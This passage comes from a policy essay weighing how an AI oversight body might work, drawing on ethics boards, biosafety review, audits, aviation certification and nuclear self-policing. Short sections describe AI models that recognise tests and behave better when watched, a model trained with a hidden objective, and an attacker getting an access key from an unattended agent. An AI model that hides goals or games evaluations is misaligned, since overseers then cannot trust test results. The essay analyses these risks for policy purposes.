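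Thieves have already tried to get into an evaluator's systems. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents. In March, a researcher had left an AI agent running on a personal server whose login protection had failed. The attacker asked the agent for its access key and used about $600,000 worth of public model access over three weeks. METR did not notice at first because it was used to heavy usage. In May, other attackers used AI agents to search METR's systems for flaws and tried to trick its staff. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. A bug had left some data from non-public models exposed at the time, but METR found no sign that the attackers reached it. A foreign intelligence service would probably be more patient, and an oversight body with access to every developer's models would hold more that is worth stealing.

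METR's main defence is to limit who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage from a leak, but it also makes oversight harder, because an evaluator who finds a new kind of failure at one company may not be able to warn a colleague testing a rival's model.

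Evaluators could also leave the models where they are. OpenAI provides devices and workspace on its own premises, so a thief who broke into Transluce's office could steal notes but not a model. However, this arrangement gives the company control of the computers the inspectors use. EconoTimes also carried a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for foreign states. An oversight body would therefore add another target for secrets that are already at risk.

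Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to trust the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders still have no way to check those conclusions.

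A public body could reduce this problem by showing the full file to a second group, such as a committee of legislators with security clearance. It could also publish much of the evidence later. Free models tend to match the leading ones within months, so many commercial secrets from a May review would be worth little two years later. Instructions for making a weapon would still have to stay secret.

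Too much secrecy is also dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations fears that the body could become a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections. And if officials were too afraid of leaks to allow tests for dangerous abilities, the United States might first learn about those abilities from an adversary.

### How many people it would take

Suppose eight developers each submit five models a year, which makes 40 reviews. If each takes 30 days, the maximum in Hassabis's plan, an average of 3.3 reviews run at once:

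40 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3

With 12 evaluators on each review, the body needs about 40 evaluators.

That is a minimum. If one model in four needs a second review after changes, and each developer also has two models a year that only its own staff use, the total rises to 66 reviews and about 65 evaluators. Reviews of internal models might be shorter. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses newly trained frontier models for research, according to EconoTimes. Developers also tend to release models in clusters. If the oversight body received six submissions in the same month, it would need 72 evaluators or have to delay some reviews.

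Twelve people working for 30 days would put in about 51 person-weeks. That looks modest given how much work evaluators now put into narrower assessments. METR's assessment at Anthropic, which dealt mainly with how fast AI was speeding up research, took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and included some 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will spend about 104 person-weeks on whether models try to subvert human control. If all 40 reviews took as much work as Apollo's, the body would need 80 evaluators, not counting those needed to test for biological and cyber dangers.

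Existing public bodies vary widely in size:

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A small team | $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | About €46.5 million at its launch |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 in 2025 | Just under $1 billion a year |

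The British institute comes closest to having enough people, but many of them do research rather than review models, and it has no power to forbid a release. It has also depended heavily on a few individuals. Until September, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The EU AI Office has a similar number of staff, but they also promote AI research and help businesses follow the law. At $400,000 per evaluator in pay and overheads, the 65 evaluators would cost $26 million a year, excluding computing power. That is more than twice what Congress gave CAISI's predecessor.

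The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees more than 90 power reactors as well as medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. It usually keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and it employs lawyers, researchers and security staff, whom the estimate for AI leaves out. Its funding partly protects its independence. Companies pay for nearly all of its budget through compulsory fees, but Congress sets the amount, so a company that dislikes a decision cannot cut off the money.

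Hiring enough evaluators may be harder than funding them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, seven times the 2024 budget of CAISI's predecessor. Yet METR lists only nine model evaluations for 2025, less than a quarter of the 40 reviews assumed here. METR also works with the UK institute and gives the EU AI Office technical help, so a new regulator that hired its staff would leave both with less support and weaken one of the existing outside checks on the companies.

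A body with 40 evaluators could review major models more thoroughly if it spent less time on minor updates. Suppose 30 of the 40 submissions are minor updates, and three people can check each one in a week. Teams of 12 could then spend almost four months on each of the ten major models, about as long as Apollo has at OpenAI. Reviews of that length would have to begin during training. The body would also have to sort the submissions correctly, although developers would have a strong incentive to describe major changes as minor updates.

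## Can a committee recognise a dangerous system in time?

The argument for AI review boards relies on the record of older boards. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that university ethics boards had managed to regulate how scientists run experiments. Few people would dispute that, but a board can regulate experiments without preventing any injuries. An AI review board would have to identify dangerous projects early enough to stop them, and it is much less clear that the older boards can do this.

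### One study, many ethics boards

Researchers who run a study at several hospitals often need approval from each hospital's ethics board, so their records show how differently boards treat the same proposal. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* covers an observational study of brain injury. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* follows two studies through 35 boards and cites an American study of cystic fibrosis genetics. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a low-risk American project to improve the quality of care.

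| Study | Boards | How their treatment of it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain injury | 66 | Approval took from 1 to 535 days, with a median of 114 |
| Two studies of vulnerable patients | 35 | A final decision took from 0 to 139 days, with a median of 38.5 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 31 | 24 boards gave it a full review, and 7 gave it a shorter one |
| Quality of care | 14 | 12 boards gave it a shorter review and 2 a full one; 11 sites had to document consent |

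Seven boards thought the cystic fibrosis study posed too little risk to need a full review, while 24 reviewed it in full. An AI board's main job would be to make this kind of judgement about risk.

The delays would also be a problem for AI, because 114 days is a large part of the time between one leading model and the next. Two levels of review made the delays worse. The median time was 98 days in European countries where one central approval was enough for every hospital, and 189 days where other hospitals also needed an extensive local review. Jordan's design would send the most dangerous AI projects through both local and federal review.

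All 66 European boards eventually approved the brain injury study, so they agreed that it should go ahead. Comparing how boards review the same study can show that they are slow and inconsistent, but not whether they catch dangerous proposals, because researchers don't send truly dangerous studies to dozens of hospitals.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, once tested three commercial boards that review research on human subjects by sending them a fake proposal. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how its investigators invented companies, forged documents and made up a medical device. They based the device on a real product that the FDA had taken off the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. Two boards rejected the proposal, and a reviewer called it "the riskiest thing I've ever seen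 on this board". The third, Coast IRB, approved it and soon afterwards announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test suggests that competent reviewers can recognise a danger that resembles one they already know. It also shows why it matters who chooses the reviewer, because a company with a risky product would have wanted Coast as its reviewer. The FRONTIER Act would let very large AI developers hire their own verifiers, though these would need a government licence.

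*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports on a study by Lidz and colleagues, who watched boards carry out 104 reviews at ten large American medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half they did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits. Members may have weighed the risks privately before the meeting. But a consent form is easier to correct than a judgement about risk, and an AI board could easily spend its time on the developer's paperwork in the same way.

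### Why nobody has measured the harm prevented

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of ethics boards' decisions, but none of those defined either in a way that researchers could measure. Most of the 198 looked at administration, such as how long approval took, and only seven studied the people the boards are supposed to protect.

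GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two US agencies responsible for about 2,300 boards had never assessed how well reviews protect people. The agencies check whether boards follow the regulations, but not often. One aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133. GAO asked them to look for ways to measure effectiveness. They consulted experts and held meetings, but adopted no new measure. SACHRP (2023), the federal advisory committee on research with human subjects, recommended more inspections, accreditation and training, but admitted that these are only "proxies for quality and effectiveness".

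It is hard to tell whether review boards prevent harm, partly because when a board makes a researcher lower a dose, nobody finds out what the higher dose would have done. Serious injuries are rare, so comparing studies with and without review would require a great many studies, and in most countries researchers could not legally skip review for half of them. Boards are also only one of several protections, so if few patients are harmed, the reason may be careful doctors or the threat of a lawsuit.

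Ethics boards still have some use, since the abuses that led to them, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, would have trouble getting past any board today. But their record can't be used to estimate what share of dangerous AI projects a similar board would stop.

An AI board could measure its own performance better than ethics boards have, by testing itself with planted cases. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only question the model, without access to its weights or training data. A regulator could secretly include a few such models in its normal work each year and publish how many its staff caught. The results would apply only to the kinds of danger the regulator had thought to plant.

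### Asilomar and the committee that followed

The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had a more manageable task. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and matched each level with precautions. These included physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and laboratories with lower air pressure than the corridor outside, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped. They agreed to put off a few experiments, including work with genes for potent toxins. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines that its grant recipients had to follow.

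Most laboratories seem to have complied, though some violations may never have come to light. In 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco cloned a rat gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory destroyed the material and repeated the work. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave genetically altered cells to two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost part of his federal funding as a result.

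Compliance also became easier with time. The feared accidents did not happen, and from the late 1970s NIH relaxed the rules until most ordinary experiments were exempt. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a temporary burden, but weaker evidence about whether AI companies would accept one that grew as their systems became more dangerous.

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on the guidelines and reviewed the experiments that needed special permission. It later examined gene therapy trials in public meetings, including the first one approved in the United States, in 1990. In 1997 it lost its power to approve these trials because the FDA also reviewed them, but it continued to discuss new ones.

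The committee's best-known failure came in 1999, when 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When the committee discussed the trial four years earlier, a reviewer had worried that it was too dangerous for volunteers whose disease was under control. The committee approved it after the researchers agreed to deliver the virus by a different route. The FDA later let them go back to the original route, and nobody told the committee. After Gelsinger's death, researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events in trials that used the same type of virus. The rules required them to report these events to NIH promptly, but they had done so for only 39.

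In this case a reviewer recognised the danger in time, but the committee then lost track of the project. An AI board could also lose track of a model if it approved the model and never heard about later changes. NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials in 2019, by which time it thought they duplicated other oversight.

### Local biosafety committees

Biosafety committees at universities and hospitals do most of the daily work under the NIH guidelines. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of these committees for their meeting minutes. Many could not or would not supply useful ones, and some had hardly met. The group's later records requests revealed that Texas A&M University had failed to tell federal authorities about a worker who caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006. The government suspended the university's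 work with the most dangerous agents, and the university paid $1 million to settle the case.

Outsiders had little evidence about the committees beyond a campaign group's survey and one scandal, which are not a representative audit. NIH did not tell institutions to post their committees' minutes online until June 2025.

The committees' official duties also have a large gap, because the guidelines cover genetically altered material. A laboratory can work with a naturally dangerous virus without committee review, although some institutions voluntarily extend the committee's duties. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines, which are almost 50 years old, with a policy that covers all biohazards. Under the policy, institutions would have to report any incident at the two highest containment levels, even a potential exposure, and promise compliance in writing every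 four years. Like the guidelines, the policy would apply only to institutions that take NIH money, so a private laboratory that takes none could ignore it. An AI board that got its authority from research grants would have the same weakness, because most frontier AI research is private.

### Research that could start a pandemic

The closest precedent for a board that looks for catastrophic risk is the American system for reviewing "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger traits. Debate over this research became serious when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, in work published in 2012. The government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, and in 2017 it introduced a review by the Department of Health and Human Services for projects likely to create more dangerous versions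 of potential pandemic pathogens.

Very few projects reached that review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH had referred four by July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. GAO's account draws on the department's own published record, and on that evidence the panel influenced the cases it saw. The account contradicts the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which says the panel let almost all the experiments proceed without modification.

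The weaker part of the system was the referral, in which NIH decided which of its own projects the department should see. NIH had judged in advance that an American group's work on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan did not qualify for the department's review, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that the group should have reported this immediately, which the group disputed. NIH also said that the project's viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The mouse result surprised the people who had classified the project, and AI developers are often surprised by what a new model can do.

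In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy within 120 days. It took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that is likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. For projects that might cross this line, it sets up a chain of checks:

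1. Researchers decide whether their own project might qualify, and confirm the answer in writing.
2. If it might, they and a panel of at least five experts at their institution assess its risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the forbidden result.
3. A single federal review body, with no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
4. If an approved project unexpectedly seems to cross the line, the researchers must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

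The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers answered "no". A researcher who falsely answered "no" would have at least a three-in-four chance of avoiding a random audit that year. Funding agencies are also supposed to check every answer, and an institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for a violation. An AI regulator that let developers classify their own updates as minor would need similar audits and penalties.

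Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the old rules were based on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on what an experiment could lead to. A list is easy to apply but misses anything new. The new definition can cover an unfamiliar organism, but reasonable experts may disagree about whether a bad outcome meets the policy's test of "non-trivial likelihood". The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that banning the work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

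When the policy came out, projects that NIH had flagged in 2025 had already been on hold for about a year, and they had to stay on hold until the review body and detailed guidance existed. Some of those projects may be harmless. A government that can't yet tell which projects are dangerous can stop them all, but the longer it takes to build a working review, the more time any harmless projects lose.

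### Can tests measure danger in AI?

Biologists assessing a pathogen can at least count how many infected ferrets fall ill, but AI reviewers mostly rely on evaluations. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found technical and conceptual failings across 210 safety benchmarks. They want testers to map what a benchmark cannot measure as well as what it can.

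A common problem is saturation, where most new models score close to the maximum. If three models get 96%, 97% and 98% on a biology test, the scores don't show which could help someone make a weapon. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests no longer provide useful information, but that a harder group still separates the models. Recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world danger. Testers can therefore fix saturation for a while by writing harder questions.

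Harder questions don't help if they test the wrong skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can do well on short knowledge questions and still be poor at guiding a person through a complex experiment. Trials with novices measure this ability more directly, but Anthropic found them slow.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this has become more common. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on that recognition.

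Earlier review boards did not have this problem, since measuring a virus in a laboratory does not make it milder. Yampolskiy and Fox foresaw a version of it when they suggested that experts should review the questions people put to an isolated AI. They wrote that this could reduce the risk from systems below human intelligence but could not guarantee safety, since a more intelligent system could outwit the reviewers. Studying a model's internal activity or making tests more realistic may help. Until such methods are reliable, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

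### Do experts agree with each other?

A board that reviews research before anyone has built a system has no test results, so it must judge a written proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and AI models do a similar task. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

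| Which judgements count | Estimated agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, only those made with strong confidence | 68% |
| Also only pairs of proposals at least two points apart | 77% |

The final benchmark uses only the 92 pairs in the last row. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even that score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

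Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right, which means it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers its question. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model did very little reasoning.

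The researchers were judging which proposal was better, not which was more dangerous, and they might agree more about danger. But the 53% is still worrying for a review board, which would also have to decide the cases the benchmark could leave out because the experts were unsure. The results also give little support to using today's models to screen proposals for an overworked board. They suggest that reviewers should talk before they vote, since some disagreements arose because one person had misread the text.

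### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a board with excellent judgement would flag more harmless projects than dangerous ones if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 research proposals are dangerous and a board is right 90% of the time, about dangerous and harmless proposals alike. It catches nine of the dangerous ones and misses one, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the 108 proposals it flags are dangerous.

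The general formula, where the base rate is the share of cases that are dangerous, is:

share of flagged cases that are dangerous = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)]

Now suppose the same board reviews only frontier models, 40 a year, and again 10 are dangerous. Nobody knows the real share of frontier models that are dangerous, but it is probably much higher than for research in general, because the most capable models are the most likely to have a new dangerous ability.

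| | All AI research | Frontier models only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 40 |
| Dangerous cases | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous cases caught | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless cases wrongly flagged | 99 | 3 |
| Share of flagged cases that are dangerous | 8% | 75% |
| Share of cleared cases that are dangerous | 0.1% | 3.6% |

The board is equally skilled in both columns, but in the first column most of the projects it stops are harmless. If each of the 99 harmless projects waited 114 days, as the median European hospital did, together they would lose about 31 years of research time. Researchers would soon learn to treat a flag as a bureaucratic nuisance. In the second column a flag is a serious warning, and the board can investigate all 12 flagged models thoroughly.

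Evidence from biology suggests that the base rate for research in general could be lower than 1%. According to GAO, NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year that used agents covered by its dual-use rules, and it referred only four projects for departmental review in more than seven years. NIH may have missed some dangerous projects, but if one project in 400 were dangerous, only about 2% of the same board's flags would be correct.

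A board for all research could reduce false alarms with a second review. If another group, also right 90% of the time, examined the 108 flagged proposals, it would confirm about eight of the nine dangerous ones and wrongly confirm about ten of the harmless ones. Almost half of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the board would miss one more dangerous project. This works only if the two groups make different mistakes. If both rely on the same flawed benchmark, the second review mostly adds delay.

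However, a clearance is less reassuring when the board reviews only frontier models. In the table, one in 28 cleared frontier models is dangerous, compared with one in 892 cleared proposals. The calculation assumes that the board catches dangerous models as reliably as it clears harmless ones. If some dangerous models behaved well because they detected the tests, the board might catch only five of the ten. It would then clear 32 models, and almost one in six of them would be dangerous.

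## Does outside oversight change what companies do?

Even if a board correctly identifies a dangerous model, the developer may carry on as before. Nobody has run an experiment on how AI companies respond to oversight, but economists have run several on factories and other workplaces.

### Inspections at random

It is usually hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors tend to go where accidents have just happened, and injuries there would often fall the next year anyway. California's safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries, which removes this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency had inspected at random with 409 similar ones it could have picked but did not. Inspections reduced injury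 rates by 9.4% (margin of error about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers cut jobs, lost sales or were more likely to close.

A larger study by the same researchers makes the benefit less certain. The federal safety agency, OSHA, used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, the main analysis found 3% fewer serious injuries over four years at the workplaces chosen for inspection. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

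The two figures measure different things. The 3% comes from a simple comparison of the two groups, which understates the effect of an inspection because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years. But it is the safer figure, because the researchers had fixed that analysis in advance. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented between 0.8 and 2.4 serious injuries, depending on the estimate.

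These results modestly support AI inspections. The workplaces that were not inspected also knew that an inspector might come, so the studies don't measure the effect of that threat alone. On the other hand, a safety inspector can recognise a hazard such as an unguarded saw and fine the owner. Injuries are also common enough to count, whereas an AI oversight body would mostly try to prevent disasters that have never happened.

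More inspections don't help much if they go to the wrong plants. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the number of inspections at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more. The regulator normally visited the plants it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An AI regulator with 40 evaluators would therefore probably do better to concentrate on the models that worry it most than to give every developer equal time. It would need good information to identify those models, and Gujarat's regulator had poor information, partly because it could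 not trust its auditors.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. Auditors need a licence, which they can lose for cheating, and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. At most plants, this was less than the cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

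In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half under new rules for two years. Each rule change would have a fairly natural equivalent in AI.

| | Old rules | New rules | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The experimenters, at random | A public body assigns an evaluator to each developer |
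| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed rate | A fund that every developer must pay into |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | A second team repeats a random 20% of the readings, unannounced | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests |
| What the auditor gains from accuracy | Little | Higher pay, from the second year | A fee that partly depends on the repeat tests |

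Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut these false readings by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new ones, so the dishonesty came mainly from the old system's incentives rather than from a few bad firms.

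Plants responded by polluting less, but only the dirtiest ones made large cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues think better information mainly affected the dirtiest plants because the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or had its power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

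The experiment counts against two of the AI plans. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, and the main safeguard would be that verifiers need a government licence, which Gujarat's auditors also had. The September agreement between the White House and six AI companies lets each company appoint its own auditor and has no announced penalties, so it lacks both things that seem to have mattered in Gujarat.

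The comparison calls for caution. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. A second team measuring the same chimney a week later can expect a similar result, but two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model. An AI evaluator also needs months to learn how a company works, so randomly assigning evaluators every year would waste a lot of time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for audits like that. They also expect an auditor's reputation to matter more in a market with few audit firms, but add that American experience shows reputation alone isn't enough.

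### Credit ratings before 2008

The experience they have in mind includes credit ratings. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and three companies issue most of the world's ratings. Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose the agency and paid for the rating. Many pension funds and other investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so a top grade was very valuable. A bank could try several agencies and hire the most generous one. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

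Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link such errors to money. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the staff who dealt with new business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

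The rating agencies' fees were part of the problem, but their models also gave too little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made that mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI evaluators with the rating agencies, and the comparison holds in one worrying respect, because a firm that audits frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients and losing one would hurt it badly.

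In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, much as the experimenters assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never set up an assignment system. Borrowers still choose and pay the agencies that issue most ratings. This reform failed even though the financial crisis was only two years old, so it would be wise to decide who hires AI auditors before there is an audit industry to defend the existing arrangement.

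### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than letting companies choose their inspectors. Under a programme that Congress mandated, it lets employees of manufacturers such as Boeing do part of its certification work on the government's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight control program called MCAS had wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

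The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) describes how the FAA's oversight of Boeing failed. Boeing did not tell the FAA that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA also failed to tell it about possible safety problems. In other cases, the FAA's own specialists objected, but their managers overruled them at Boeing's request.

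The committee's Democratic majority wrote that report, but an audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, supports much of it. The auditors found that the delegation programme did not make Boeing's certification staff independent enough. They also found that the FAA badly misunderstood MCAS, even though both it and Boeing had followed the established process. The FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in an existing type of aircraft, and key FAA engineers did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported. An AI company acting in good faith could end up in the same position if the rules treated a powerful new tool as a minor update.

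The House investigators also accused the FAA of capture, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In the classic explanation of capture, which the economist George Stigler gave in 1971, a regulated company has a lot to gain from each decision and follows all of them closely, while each member of the public has little at stake and rarely pays attention. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials get most of their information from the company, may hope to work there one day, and come to see its success as part of their job. In a draft survey, many FAA employees said their senior leaders cared more about helping the industry reach its goals than about safety.

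Capture is hard to prove because an agency that agrees with a company may be right. A pattern of agency managers overruling their own experts in the company's favour is better evidence than a friendly tone or a former company employee on the agency's staff. An AI regulator could record every such overruling and show the record to legislators.

AI has all the conditions for regulatory capture. There are few companies, they hold most of the expertise, and governments see them as national champions. Aviation had one protection that AI could copy: regulators in different jurisdictions could ground a plane independently. China grounded the 737 MAX first, and European authorities followed. The FAA grounded it only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. If an American AI regulator became too friendly with the companies it oversaw, the European Commission could still act, provided it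 had enough experts to reach its own view.

Delegation does not always fail. Manufacturers' engineers have done work for the FAA for decades, during which flying became far safer. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by the early 1990s, although airlines flew at least ten times as much. Manufacturers had their own strong reasons to make aircraft safe, since crashes are public, investigators publish their causes, and frightened passengers avoid flying.

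The FAA has also found a sensible way to decide when to trust Boeing again. It took over the final checks on every new 737 MAX in 2019 and on 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors did these checks in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA returned the checks to Boeing in July. These checks covered finished aircraft, not new designs like MCAS, and Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results. Still, an AI regulator could use the same method, testing every second model itself until its results agreed with the company's.

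The FAA also used a penalty between a fine and a ban. After a panel flew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to producing 38 of the planes a month, and it had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. An AI regulator could similarly cap the number of customers who may use a model whose safety is in doubt.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best example of industry self-policing. American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),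 calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Around 2010, a team of about 20 people, some of them from rival plants, inspected each plant every two years. The work took five or six weeks, and the plant received a grade from one (the best) to five, which the public never saw. Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a four had to explain it to the others on the spot.

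Executives had reasons to care beyond embarrassment. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support to recognizing that one utility's actions affect all the others. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed the whole industry, which is why Rees titled the main book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Utilities also had a financial reason, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute if a major accident happens at anyone's plant, as Reddy explains in a newsletter about AI insurance. The utilities' insurer also looked at the grades when it set premiums, and a utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance. Most utilities were local monopolies at the time, so they lost nothing by lending engineers to each other.

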